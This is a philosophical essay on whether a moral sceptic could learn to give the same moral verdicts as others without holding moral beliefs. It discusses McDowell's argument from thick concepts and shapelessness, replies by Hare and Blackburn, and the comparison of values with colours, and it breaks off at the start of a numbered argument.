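# Can a moral sceptic learn to judge as we do without moral belief?

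## The sceptic, the skill and the training argument

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they call an act wrong or a person kind, whether such moral judgements can be true, and why they tend to affect what people do. Other parts of ethics study which acts are wrong. A moral sceptic is someone who denies moral claims or suspends judgement on them. People usually ask whether sceptics are mistaken, but one can also ask how much of moral life a sceptic could master while remaining a sceptic.

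The trained sceptic is an imagined woman whose moral verdicts match those of her parents and teachers, either because they brought her up to judge as they do or because she taught herself to as an adult. She calls a cruel remark cruel, thinks a broken promise needs an apology, and judges equally well in cases that nobody prepared her for. But she says she believes none of it. Either she is right, and the skill of moral judgement can exist without moral belief, or she has moral beliefs that she disowns. The answer matters beyond her case, because if the skill guaranteed the belief, anyone could learn what a person values by watching how well she judges.

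### Judgement, belief and motive

A verdict is what someone says about a case, and a moral judgement is the state of mind that a sincere verdict expresses. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, treats it as agreed that moral judgements are psychological attitudes; the dispute is over which kind.

Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is for the world to fit it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none has reason to drop the belief, whereas someone who wants milk there has reason to go to the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that a state no evidence could change would therefore hardly count as a belief, whereas a desire can properly persist when the world doesn't match it. Motivation, in this literature, means feeling at least some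 pull towards acting, though the pull may be weak and other desires may defeat it. Philosophers want to explain why this pull follows moral judgement so regularly. People who judge that they ought to keep a promise ordinarily feel some inclination to keep it, and if they change their minds, the inclination ordinarily changes too.

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs. Its rival, non-cognitivism, takes them to be attitudes of another kind, such as approval or planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* divides non-cognitivism into two claims, that moral sentences do not state anything that could be true or false in a substantial sense, and that the states of mind they express are not beliefs. Non-cognitivists disagree about what moral sentences do instead. For A. J. Ayer, saying that stealing money is wrong was like saying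 "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. R. M. Hare compared moral judgements to commands that apply to everyone in similar circumstances, including the speaker. Allan Gibbard first proposed that they express acceptance of a system of norms, and later that they express something close to an intention or plan. Many current versions allow that moral sentences also express beliefs in a secondary way.

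This dispute affects how we should interpret the trained sceptic when she says "I have no moral beliefs". If strict non-cognitivism is correct, that is true of everyone, so she has told us nothing distinctive about herself. Her claim does distinguish her if she means that she also lacks whatever attitude other people express with moral words, whether that is disapproval or commitment to a plan.

### Four figures close to the trained sceptic

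An error theorist is a cognitivist, since she holds that moral judgements are beliefs that aim at truth, but she thinks they are never true when they ascribe moral properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this with the atheist's view that religious believers make real assertions but the world contains nothing that would make them true. The error theorist can agree that eating meat is not wrong, as long as she means only that "eating meat is wrong" isn't true and adds no positive claim about what people may do. Her theory does not settle how she will talk, and Svoboda (2015) reports that error theorists disagree about whether to abolish moral talk, treat it as a useful fiction or retain it. One who treated it as a fiction, and did so skilfully, could give every verdict that we give, and would then be a trained sceptic with a worked-out theory.

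Other sceptics do not claim that moral judgements are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) describes Pyrrhonian sceptics, who refuse to say either that anyone has moral knowledge or that nobody has. Doubting a moral claim is easily confused with doubting whether one is justified in believing it. The entry notes that someone who doubts only whether moral beliefs are *justified* can still hold them as firmly as anybody else, and be just as motivated by them. Such a person still has moral beliefs, so she is not the trained sceptic considered here, who also suspends judgement on the moral claims themselves. Asked whether the cruel remark was wrong, the trained sceptic can say what people with our training would answer, but she has no opinion on whether they are right.

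PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, defines an amoralist as someone who can judge that she herself is morally obliged to do something and have no motivation to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible, so it is safer to say that she *seems* to make sincere moral judgements. Hare offered those who doubt it an explanation, which is that some people use moral words in inverted commas. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that others call it wrong. Unlike the amoralist, who seems to have moral beliefs but lacks the motivation to act on them, the trained sceptic denies having the beliefs, and her denial leaves open what motivates her.

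An outsider to a culture, such as an anthropologist, can learn to tell which acts a community counts as sacrilege, though she may never come to think that sacrilege is bad. Concepts like sacrilege both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" and "brave" do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the name "thick concepts" for them in 1985. But the anthropologist has a morality of her own, which may explain much of her ability, since a person who already cares about some things can guess what it would be like to care about others. The trained sceptic claims to have no morality to draw on in this way.

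### Two senses of competence

How much can the sceptic do? An example in *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979), which defends the Socratic idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge, helps distinguish two answers. In it, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to being comforted.

Suppose that two guests both know about the friend, and both would say, if asked, that one ought to go. Their answers also change together when the case changes. They would agree that one may stay if the friend only wants to grumble about a parking fine, and that one should probably wait until morning if he has asked to be left alone. Both guests have *verdict competence*, which means that they reliably give the same moral verdicts as skilled members of the practice, in familiar and new cases.

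One of them has more than verdict competence. Nobody had to put the question to her. She noticed on the telephone that the friend's voice was flat, and from then on his trouble was what stood out about the evening. She can explain why it matters, and she would feel uneasy if she stayed at the party. In McDowell's account, the party's attractions are silenced for a virtuous person in such a case, which means that for the moment they count as no reason at all, rather than as a reason that is outweighed. That is a demanding ideal, and ordinary skill may fall well short of it. *Full competence* requires only verdict competence together with seeing cases, giving reasons and responding emotionally as members of the practice do.

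Neither definition mentions belief. If full competence included moral belief by definition, a fully competent sceptic would be a contradiction, and there would be nothing to investigate.

### The training argument

Here is a line of reasoning on which she is impossible anyway.

1. One can acquire the skill of giving reliable moral verdicts, in new cases as well as familiar ones, only by training one's own responses.
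2. Whoever has gone through that training sees cases as calling for action or feeling.
3. To see cases in that way is to hold moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs move the people who hold them.

It follows that a fully competent sceptic is wrong to think she is a sceptic, because she has moral beliefs and the motives that come with them. Observers have to rely mostly on her verdicts. But if good verdicts in new cases require trained responses, and trained responses bring those beliefs and motives with them, then her competence shows that she shares our values, in that the same things matter to her and move her.

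"Training argument" is a working label for an argument reconstructed from parts. The philosophers who supplied the parts were mostly addressing other questions, and none of them should be held responsible for the whole. Each of the neighbouring figures would refute a different premise. An anthropologist who learned to judge sacrilege perfectly without sharing the concern behind it would be a counterexample to premise 1. An error theorist who saw cases as we do but held no moral beliefs would refute premise 3, and a real amoralist would refute premise 4.

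McDowell comes nearest to defending all four premises, though he writes about the virtuous person and does not discuss a sceptic. To support the first, he begins by claiming that no set of rules captures a mature moral outlook. However carefully we wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some case. So a teacher cannot give the pupil a formula. She tells or shows the pupil what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and the pupil then goes on to new cases without further advice. McDowell explains that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, such teaching changes and enriches a person's sensitivity to similarities between situations. He argues that the pupil's success would be harder to understand if it depended on secretly working out a formula from the first few cases, since the pupil would then have to divine a principle that no one can state.

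McDowell backs this with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, but then continues 1004, 1008. Any finite run of correct answers is compatible with a later departure like this. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, our confidence that a pupil will go on as we do rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who included shared interests and feelings in that background. This is why premise 1 refers to training *responses*. The word "only" needs further support, which comes from the thesis of shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative concept covers share no pattern that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms.

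The central notion in premise 2 is salience, a term McDowell takes from David Wiggins. Several facts about an evening may each be able to move a person: the friend is in trouble, the host has gone to some expense, the music is good. No ranking drawn up in advance determines which should win. The fact that stands out to a person as salient reflects their conception of how to live, and to see a fact as salient in this sense is already to see it as a reason to act. McDowell calls this state "essentially practical". He writes about requirements on behaviour, so the mention of feeling in premise 2 is an addition.

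The third premise connects seeing cases in the trained way with having moral beliefs. McDowell argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and that such a sensitivity gives knowledge. On the traditional account, knowing something involves believing it. The person need not put the belief in moral terms, and may think of the act merely as the thing to do. McDowell starts from kindness because hardly anyone will deny that kind people get such questions right, and this choice matters to the argument. He draws on sensibility theory, the view he shares with Wiggins that values are real but perceptible only through trained human responses. The third premise requires more than cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which the error theorist also accepts. It adds that anyone who sees cases in the trained way has thereby made the judgement. Non-cognitivists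 reject the premise as it stands, though many could accept a version with "approval" or "plans" in place of "beliefs".

Premise 4 has the most defenders. It is a form of motivational internalism, the view that moral judgement is necessarily connected with motivation, either unconditionally or under stated conditions. On the unconditional version in Bromwich (2013), necessarily, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I will have a motivation to do it. This leaves open whether the judgement is a belief, so non-cognitivists can be internalists while rejecting the premise's talk of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thomas Nagel, McDowell, Mark Platts, David McNaughton, Jonathan Dancy, Thomas Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau among those who think that moral beliefs can themselves give rise to motivation. Some say that the belief motivates a person directly,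 others that it first produces a desire. McDowell and Margaret Little claim this power only for beliefs that belong to a complete view of the situation, the kind that a virtuous person has. When someone seems to see what the virtuous person sees and still does nothing, McDowell, following Aristotle, says that a contrary desire has clouded her view, so she did not fully see it.

All of them oppose the Humean theory of motivation, on which belief never motivates anyone without a separate desire. Michael Smith accepts the Humean theory but is still an internalist. He described what he called the moral problem, which Finlay sets out as three plausible claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgements are beliefs, moral judgements motivate, and motivation requires a desire distinct from any belief. Premises 3 and 4 depend on the first two claims, which are hard to reconcile with the third. In Smith's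 version of internalism, motivation reliably follows judgement in a good and strong-willed person, but depression or weakness of will can break the connection. Motivational externalists reject premise 4 altogether. They think a moral judgement motivates only with the help of a separate desire, and that a person can judge perfectly well without that desire.

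## Can an outsider learn to apply moral concepts?

People learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones without having any feelings about mushrooms. They check the gills, stem and smell, and with enough practice can sort new specimens as well as their teachers. If someone could learn to sort acts into cruel and not cruel in this way, premise 1 of the training argument would be false, because she would judge new cases reliably without her feelings having played any part. McDowell doubts that anyone could. He suggests that cruel acts may have nothing in common that a person could pick out without evaluating the acts.

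### Thick concepts and the two-part analysis

Roberts (2011) points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell had evaluation in general in mind. Most later discussion has been about thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, because it is especially tempting to separate their description from their evaluation. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, do little besides evaluate. In an example from Kirchin's (2017) *Thick Evaluation*, someone who says that it would be wrong to walk along a cliff edge gives you a reason to keep off it, while someone who calls the edge dangerous also gives you some idea of what it is like, perhaps that it is high or crumbling. Thick concepts are common outside ethics too, as when we call a film dull, a garden cluttered or a teacher wise.

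Hare and Charles Stevenson, an early non-cognitivist, thought that a thick concept has two parts, a description and an evaluation. As Roberts sets out their idea, an act is tactful if and only if it is T and is good in virtue of being T, where "T" stands for some description free of evaluation. The words "in virtue of" are needed because an act that was T but good for some unrelated reason would not be what we mean by tactful. Hare added that if you judge an act good because it is T, then to be logically consistent you must judge anything else that is T good as well.

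If this is correct, the descriptive part alone determines which acts the concept applies to. Someone who learned to recognise T could tell tactful acts from tactless ones without approving of the tactful ones. The trained sceptic would then be easy to explain as someone who had learned the descriptive part of our moral vocabulary without adopting the evaluative part.

### McDowell's argument

McDowell attacked this picture in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). His targets were Hare and the error theorist J. L. Mackie, who both held that values are not part of the world as it is independently of us. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) reconstructs McDowell's argument. On the view he opposes, using a value concept involves two separable things: a sensitivity to some feature that is there whatever anyone values, and a tendency to take up an attitude towards it.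 McDowell calls separating them "disentangling". If this is always possible, then every value concept has a corresponding non-evaluative feature that competent users track. A person could then learn to track that feature by itself. He could predict which acts a community would call brave, including acts of a kind he had never met, without trying to understand what its members admire about them.

McDowell asks whether someone could plausibly always do this, and expects us to say no. If we agree, we should conclude that no such feature exists for some value concepts, and that the two-part picture is wrong about them.

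Blomberg calls the imagined observer Theo and describes him as an anthropologist who watches an alien community in an extremely disengaged way. Theo's handicap is that he doesn't even try to make sense of the community's admiration. McDowell sees no difficulty in predicting how people will use a word without sharing their admiration, but he doubts that someone could do it without trying to make sense of that admiration.

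McDowell gives a reason to expect Theo to fail. However many cruel acts we list and describe in neutral terms, there may be no way, in those terms, of grouping just those acts together. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the evaluative supervenes on the non-evaluative, which means that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If one remark was cruel and another wasn't, the words, the tone or what the speaker knew must have differed. McDowell argues that it doesn't follow, though it is natural to infer, that all cruel remarks share some non-evaluative feature that Theo could find if he looked hard enough. Similarly, two exam scripts cannot deserve different marks unless their words differ somewhere, but the first-class scripts need not have any pattern of words in common.

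Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist who replied to McDowell in the same year, called this idea "shapelessness". Roberts explains that a concept's shape is whatever unites the things that fall under it. If "cruel" is shapeless, cruel acts are united by their cruelty and by no non-evaluative feature. McDowell adds that inventing a neutral word for the class would not help Theo, since he might be able to learn that word only by first learning "cruel".

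### Trying out a rule for "cruel"

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little, who lists kicking a dog and teasing a sensitive person among the endless ways of being cruel. Suppose Theo has written down both, and has also heard people call it cruel to shut a kitten in a drawer or to wake a prisoner whenever he falls asleep. He looks for what the four acts share and arrives at a rule that fits everything in his notebook: an act is cruel if it causes another creature pain or distress.

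The outsider then visits a hospital and watches a doctor perform a spinal tap, which is Little's own contrasting case. The procedure hurts, so it is cruel by the outsider's rule, but nobody there thinks it is. He adds an exception for pain inflicted to benefit the sufferer.

That evening a father entertains his son's friends with the story of how long the boy went on wetting the bed. Because he means to benefit his son by toughening him up, the joke does not count as cruel under Theo's amended rule, but everyone else at the table thinks it was. Theo could instead require that the pain actually do the sufferer good. But a spinal tap that finds nothing wrong may do the patient no good and still not be cruel, and a dentist who works slowly because he enjoys seeing people wince is cruel even if he mends the tooth well. The rule also fails when a cruel act causes no distress. Some office workers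 play a cruel joke on a foreign colleague by teaching him an obscene phrase and telling him that it means "good morning". He uses it all week and is delighted that everyone laughs.

Neglect is a further problem for Theo's rule. A woman stops answering her father's calls, knowing that he sits by the telephone. She hasn't done anything to him in the ordinary sense, so Theo must extend his rule to omissions. But then he must also call parents cruel for letting a baby cry for ten minutes so that she learns to fall asleep, and many people would disagree. He might require an intention to hurt, but Little also thinks that forgetting to invite someone to a party might be cruel, and a person who forgets doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

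Theo could improve his rule by defining cruelty as causing needless suffering, humiliating people or neglecting them, but this puts evaluations into the rule. To decide whether suffering was needless, he has to decide whether what it achieved was worth it, and neglect is a failure to give care that someone ought to have had. Kirchin raises the same complaint against defining wisdom as the use of sufficient understanding and relevant knowledge. The definition looks neutral, but working out what is sufficient or relevant is a large part of being wise.

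Kirchin also describes a case in which the verdict keeps changing as we add facts. It may be cruel to refuse chocolate to a small child who badly wants it, but it can be kind if the refusal protects her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it may be kinder to share the chocolate. He calls this "outrunning", because the concept seems to run ahead of any list of descriptive features we might draw up.

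These cases are good evidence that short rules fail. They also suggest why, since pain, intention and omission each count towards cruelty in some settings but not in others. They are much weaker evidence against very long rules. Kirchin admits this, although he himself believes that thick concepts cannot be divided into parts. If there were only finitely many ways for an act to be kind, even 20,005 of them, a diligent person could in principle list them all. To rule that out, there would have to be infinitely many *types* of kind act, not just infinitely many possible kind acts. The only support Kirchin finds for this stronger claim is examples like the chocolate and a prior suspicion that no neutral description will do. He concludes that the argument, in its usual form, begs the question.

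Kirchin thinks we still have a reason to doubt that we are all following a descriptive pattern. Even if Theo hit on the right list, he could never tell that he had, because the next case might always surprise him, whereas the rest of us apply "kind" with some confidence, even to most new cases. But this reason is weak, as Kirchin more or less concedes, because people can confidently use a pattern they can't state. A native speaker of English knows that "a big red bus" is right and "a red big bus" is wrong, but may not know the rule.

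### No pattern, or no way in

So far we have discussed two claims together. One is shapelessness, the claim that cruel acts share no non-evaluative pattern. The other is that an outsider who makes no evaluations could not learn to apply the word "cruel". Roberts shows that one of these claims can be true without the other.

Shapelessness would explain why Theo fails, since there would be no pattern for him to find. But he might also fail because the pattern is too complicated for him to spot. Roberts describes an analysis of "tactful" on which a tactful act is good and has certain properties, all connected with concern for other people's feelings, that make anything that has them good. The word's meaning specifies the general sort of property but not which ones they are. On this account there is a neutral pattern that an outsider could find in principle, though he would be very unlikely to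 do so without going through the evaluations himself.

Blackburn's example of a sneering use of "fat" shows that an outsider can misapply a word even when its description and attitude are separate. People who look down on fat people, he says, may not have applied the word to the singer Luciano Pavarotti, because he was so far from contemptible in other ways. Everyone they do apply it to is fat, so the word has a clear descriptive part, and the attitude is a separate addition. Yet someone who had noticed only the fatness would wrongly apply the word to Pavarotti. Roberts concludes that the argument from Theo's failure defeats only the simplest two-part analysis, in which the descriptive part alone determines where the word applies. It does not show that description and evaluation are inseparable.

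This weakens the attempt to use Theo to refute non-cognitivism, but it is compatible with the training argument. Premise 1 requires only that people cannot become reliable at applying thick concepts if they keep their own responses out of their judgments. It does not require thick concepts to be indivisible or even shapeless.

Väyrynen argues that shapelessness does little to support that claim, because non-evaluative words can be shapeless too. We probably cannot say what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or some equivalent. Biologists may be unable to define some bodily structures in terms of genes and cells, because those structures keep their role in development even when some of the underlying genes or cells change. Perhaps we cannot define "horse" or "red" in independent terms either. On Väyrynen's view, outrunning shows at most that no one can say which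 things are cruel without relying on an understanding of "cruel". That leaves open whether the understanding has to involve any valuing. Biologists need long training to see that two structures are of the same kind, but they can see this without caring about either structure.

McDowell answers this by accepting the comparison. He thinks, as his use of the adding pupil showed, that even arithmetic depends on trained inclinations. Väyrynen replies that such a sweeping view is highly controversial, and that most philosophers who appeal to shapelessness show no sign of wanting to adopt it. The view also creates a problem for the training argument. If "training one's own responses" covers what happens to a child who learns to add 2, then premise 1 is probably true, but a moral sceptic can readily accept it, because learning to add does not give anyone a concern for numbers. Premise 2, that whoever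 has had the training sees cases as calling for action or feeling, would then need a separate argument.

Väyrynen gives another reason to think Theo's position is less hopeless than it looked. The standards for many evaluative words vary with the setting, as they do for "tall", and once the setting has fixed a standard, the pattern may be quite plain. Suppose that a selfish person is one who puts her own happiness ahead of some greater amount of happiness for others. If we know how much greater it has to be in the present conversation, we can apply the word without further evaluation. Something similar may hold for "a good philosopher", once a hiring committee has agreed that originality and clarity count for more than rigour. This helps less with a word like "cruel", because people seldom state the standard they are using, and Theo would face his original difficulty of working it out from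 what they say about cases.

### Hare's and Blackburn's replies

Hare thought the argument feeble. In a passage Blomberg quotes, Hare imagines being a hard-bitten person who can recognise the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them. He then considers someone whose qualities differ slightly from those in the familiar examples. Hare sees no difficulty in predicting that people who esteem kindness will esteem this person too and call him kind. He needs only to be confident that they will esteem the person, whether or not he does.

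Blomberg objects that Hare assumes there is an existing descriptive sense of "kind" from which one can extrapolate, which is exactly what McDowell questions. Blomberg also objects that Hare takes his opponents to believe that one must share an evaluation to predict its use, which McDowell explicitly denies. Both objections seem right. Still, Hare's hard-bitten person may be able to do what Hare claims, if he does it by thinking about what other people care about. He looks very like the trained sceptic, though his ability doesn't support the two-part analysis.

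In a subtler reply, Blackburn grants that some evaluative concepts may be shapeless but denies that this harms non-cognitivism. McDowell had assumed that if our attitudes don't attach to a real kind of thing, calling acts kind or cruel is a sort of "sounding off", with no consistency to it. Blackburn thinks we can be consistent in a more modest way. It bothers us to find that we have reacted differently to two cases and can't point to any difference between them, but we don't demand that everything we react to in the same way form a single kind. "Funny" is one of his examples of a shapeless concept. We don't expect all funny things to share a neutral feature, and we can still argue about whether a joke is funny.

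This is an effective defence of non-cognitivism, and Blomberg judges that critics have not shown why it fails. But it matters for Theo, because if our amusement is what unites the class of funny things, a person with no sense of humour will have great difficulty predicting what we will laugh at next. Blackburn accepts this, so on his view something like premise 1 is true of shapeless concepts, for a reason that doesn't depend on values being real.

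Blomberg reports that Blackburn's examples of shapeless concepts are "funny", "gross" and "divine", whereas Blackburn thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do have a descriptive shape. We know roughly what sort of thing a courageous person has done, namely overcome dangers that would have daunted others. But defenders of shapelessness can agree that thick concepts have a rough descriptive range, so this does little to settle whether they are shapeless. Theo's first rule for "cruel" captured that range quite well but still failed in the cases of the spinal tap and the office joke.

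### Learning from a finite number of examples

Every competent speaker was once in something like Theo's position. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts cruel, and soon she applies the word to new acts, mostly as everyone else does. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), argue from such facts that moral concepts must have a pattern. If nothing connected the examples with the new cases, the child could learn nothing from the examples, and her later agreement with us would be an extraordinary coincidence.

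McDowell can answer that there is an evaluative pattern, which the child grasps by coming to see that the acts are cruel. But she can detect cruelty only through what she sees and hears, such as the words of a remark, the tone and the look on the victim's face. Blackburn, as Blomberg reports him, similarly argues that anyone who wants to explain moral judgement as part of nature has to suppose that people judge differently because they have encountered different natural features. He adds that concepts with a shape should be easier to teach, so we should expect most of our concepts to have one.

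Blomberg summarises Jonathan Dancy's argument that a learner could possibly master a shapeless concept in either of two ways, both drawn from psychology. In connectionist models, networks of simple units learn to classify examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections, without being given a rule. According to prototype theories, people classify things by their overall resemblance to typical cases.

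It is doubtful that Dancy showed quite this much. A network that has learned to classify acts does move from their features to verdicts in some regular way, even if the regularity is too complicated for anyone to write down usefully. If that counts as a pattern, Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there must be one. Väyrynen insists that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, and that a pattern too complex for language or thought is still a pattern. Dancy's models do make it credible that a learner can pick up a classification that neither she nor her teachers could state.

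This matters more for premise 1 than what we call a pattern. Theo failed because he tried to write down a rule. Another outsider might learn as the models do, from thousands of examples, and come to recognise cruelty without a rule or any concern for the victims. Whether such a learner could match our judgements is partly an empirical question, which people now test on machines that learn moral verdicts from examples. McDowell would expect a learner without our interests and feelings to eventually apply the concept differently from us, like the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000.

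The outsider's task is also easier than many discussions suggest. Shapelessness, as Väyrynen defines it, concerns the acts that really are cruel, and skilled speakers can be mistaken about those. Verdict competence only requires agreement with the speakers, so if their mistakes are regular, the outsider can learn those too. The agreement doesn't have to be perfect, since speakers sometimes disagree among themselves. One concept that Theo can't learn to apply is enough to refute Hare, but a defender of premise 1 has to show that outsiders like Theo will fail often enough to stand out.

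### Williams's observer

Theo is an artificial figure, because real anthropologists talk to people, join in, and ask themselves how things look to their hosts. Bernard Williams considered this more ordinary kind of observer in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Blomberg quotes him as allowing that an insightful observer can come to understand and anticipate the use of a concept without sharing the values of the people who use it. But Williams adds that, in doing so, the observer has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point".

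Williams mentions in a note the more demanding idea that perhaps nobody can acquire an evaluative concept without sharing the interest behind it. He had first heard this idea from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch at a seminar in the 1950s. Kirchin thinks that "sharing the interest" can mean either sincerely making the particular evaluation or having some more general interest that the concept expresses, and he argues that the general interest is enough.

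Kirchin's example begins with an anthropologist who has our concept of taboo. She first meets people who apply the same concept to different foods and games. Then she meets a group with a concept he calls "schmaboo", which resembles taboo except that it does not apply after dark, covers only the activities of physically disabled people, and carries the death penalty. She would never adopt it. But she knows what it is to think of something as unacceptable, and she has her own ideas of blame and reasonable limits to compare with what she sees. By imagining, pretending and noticing where her guesses go wrong, she can learn how these people will apply their word, and so, in Kirchin's terms, she appreciates the evaluation without holding it.

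Other people become outsiders to a concept they once used as insiders. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members hardly ever reflect on their practices. He thought that they could have a kind of ethical knowledge, expressed in thick concepts, and that they could lose it if they began to reflect, because they would no longer find the concepts compelling. A. W. Moore (2003), whom Kirchin quotes, says that such people can no longer make the old judgements, yet may keep enough grasp of the concepts "from without" to see that the judgements amounted to knowledge. Similarly, a man who grew up among duellists and now believes that honour is nonsense may still know exactly which remarks would have led to a duel.

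Moore argues against the two-part analysis. If the evaluation were a detachable part of a thick concept, people who gave up the evaluation could keep using a neutral version of the concept, and reflection would not have destroyed anything they knew. Kirchin agrees, and explains that once people no longer value things in that way, they have no reason to group them together. This plausibly explains why words like "honour" fall out of use, but it gives us less reason to think that these people *couldn't* go on grouping things as before. The trained sceptic, who lives among people who still use the words, has plenty of reason to keep grouping things that way.

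### Does imagining an evaluation suffice?

Blomberg finds a gap in Williams's account, because nobody has clearly explained how grasping an evaluative point in imagination differs both from accepting it and from learning a neutral equivalent. If grasping the point in imagination turned out to be no different from accepting it, Foot and Murdoch's demanding idea would be right, and the observer would share the values even if she didn't want to.

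To anticipate her opponent's next move, a chess player looks at the board from his side and asks what she would do in his place. For a moment she treats the capture of her own queen as good, though she doesn't want it to happen. She relies on her own ability to choose moves, with his aim in place of hers, rather than on a formula for predicting his moves. An observer of a foreign morality may use her ability to evaluate in much the same way. She lets a case strike her as it would strike someone with the insiders' concerns, and reports the resulting judgement as theirs. Her claim about what one ought to do is then a detached statement, which describes a requirement from a point of view she need not accept.

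If this is how it works, someone can give the right verdicts without holding the evaluation. But the chess player can do it only because she knows what it is like to want to win, and Kirchin's anthropologist relies throughout on evaluative concepts of her own. Kirchin doubts that anyone could understand an alien morality using only concepts like *table* and *left* and a bare notion of being for or against things. The sceptic claims to have no morality, so it is unclear what she could use instead.

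A moral sceptic can still find a film dull or a cliff path dangerous. She knows what it is to be in pain, to be laughed at, or to wait for a call that doesn't come. With these evaluations and experiences, she can see what is bad for the victim about the office joke and the unanswered telephone. They help her less in telling the spinal tap from the slow dentist, because there she must judge how people will weigh the patient's pain against the doctor's purpose and the dentist's enjoyment. To do that, she has to imagine caring about other people's suffering in a way she may never have done. If she is fond of anyone, she can start from that fondness, which is not a moral belief. Premise 1 is most plausible for a sceptic who has never cared about anybody, because she would find this much harder.

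The difficulty is greatest for a sceptic who taught herself as an adult, because she would have to reach our verdicts by imagination alone. A sceptic whose parents brought her up to judge as they do is like the man who grew up among duellists. She has had the training, so she cannot be a counterexample to premise 1. Whether she judges as we do without moral belief depends on what the training left behind, and on whether seeing a remark as cruel, in the way she learned to, is already believing that it was cruel.

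## The comparison of values with colours, and the sceptic's reply

When the father amused his son's friends with the bed-wetting story, it struck the others at the table as cruel, and they wanted him to stop. They didn't reach this judgement by applying a rule. According to premises 2 and 3 of the training argument, everyone who has had our training sees cases in this way and so holds moral beliefs. McDowell and Wiggins defend something close to both premises by comparing values with colours. They think a trained person can notice the cruelty of a story much as anyone with good eyesight can notice the colour of a tomato. They were answering philosophers who hold that we find cruelty in the story only because we have put it there.

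### The charge of projection

David Hume wrote that the mind "spreads itself" on to the external world, and philosophers now call this projection. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, illustrates it with disgust. Suppose people who can't bear slugs come to think that slugs are disgusting whatever anyone feels about them, and that nausea is how we detect this. They are mistaken, because the property they seem to find in slugs comes from their own nausea. It can still be true that slugs are disgusting, as long as we don't mean that they would be disgusting whatever their effect on people.

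In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie claimed that we all make this mistake about moral values. We are hostile to cruelty, and we take our hostility for the perception of a wrongness that exists independently of us and guides the actions of anyone who notices it. He argued that such a property would be unlike anything else in the world, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it. If he is right, the trained sceptic is easy to explain. Her parents taught her to project her attitudes as they do, but she has since realised that she is projecting, so she doesn't believe what she seems to see.

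Blackburn agrees that we project values but denies that we need be making a mistake. He calls his position quasi-realism because he wants to show that people who are expressing attitudes are still entitled to talk as realists do. As McDowell explains it, each of us has a moral sensibility, a set of tendencies to form certain attitudes in response to certain features of situations. We approve of some sensibilities and disapprove of others, and we argue about which are better. To call a moral remark true is then to say, roughly, that the sensibility behind it stands up to the right kind of criticism. Blackburn's view is less useful to the sceptic than Mackie's, which gives her something to disbelieve, namely that things have value whatever anyone feels. On Blackburn's view, people who call the story cruel needn't be claiming that.

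### Colours and trained sensibilities

McDowell replied to Mackie in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985). A secondary quality is a property, such as colour, that we understand through the experience it produces in suitable perceivers. McDowell's definition, quoted by Halbig, Hansberger and Quante, implies that a shirt is yellow because it is disposed to look yellow in suitable conditions. Shape is a primary quality, since a geometer can explain what a sphere is without mentioning how spheres look.

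A yellow shirt is still yellow in a dark wardrobe, because it would look yellow in daylight. McDowell concludes that "subjective" can mean two things. Colour is subjective in that nobody could properly understand what yellow is without understanding what it is for something to look yellow. It doesn't follow that colour is subjective in the other sense, a figment of our experience. McDowell thinks Mackie overlooked this distinction because he assumed that we would have to be able to understand a real value without mentioning our responses, as we can a shape, and a value of that kind would indeed be strange.

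Wiggins makes a related proposal in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), treating properties and responses as pairs that develop together. People laugh at something, argue about whether it is really funny, notice more as they argue, and come to be amused by subtler things. McCauley (2007), in *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, quotes him as saying that finer perceptions can intensify and refine our responses, and that more intense responses can refine our perceptions. A small child flinches at a raised voice. Later she learns that the voice was only warning her about the stove and that her aunt's quiet remark at lunch was cruel, and in time she flinches at remarks like her aunt's instead.

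Blackburn had used a family metaphor to describe the choice between realism and projection. For the realist, moral features are the parents of our sentiments, and for a follower of Hume they are the children. McDowell suggests that they might be siblings, with neither coming first, and he uses humour to show how. If we project our amusement on to jokes, we should be able to say what amusement is without mentioning that anything is funny. An inclination to laugh isn't enough, since people also laugh when they are embarrassed. But if we can only identify amusement as finding something funny, we have no independent response to project.

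This is fairly convincing about amusement, though McDowell doesn't insist on it. He allows that disgust is different, because we can identify nausea without thinking of anything as nauseating. Some moral responses seem closer to disgust than to amusement. Toddlers often cry when another toddler cries, long before they could think of anything as cruel, and a projectivist could start from such distress. Indignation is harder to identify independently of moral belief, since an indignant person thinks that somebody has behaved badly.

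The sensibility theorists' case against the sceptic can now be set out in steps.

1. Colours are real properties of things, although we can understand them only through the experiences they produce in suitable perceivers.
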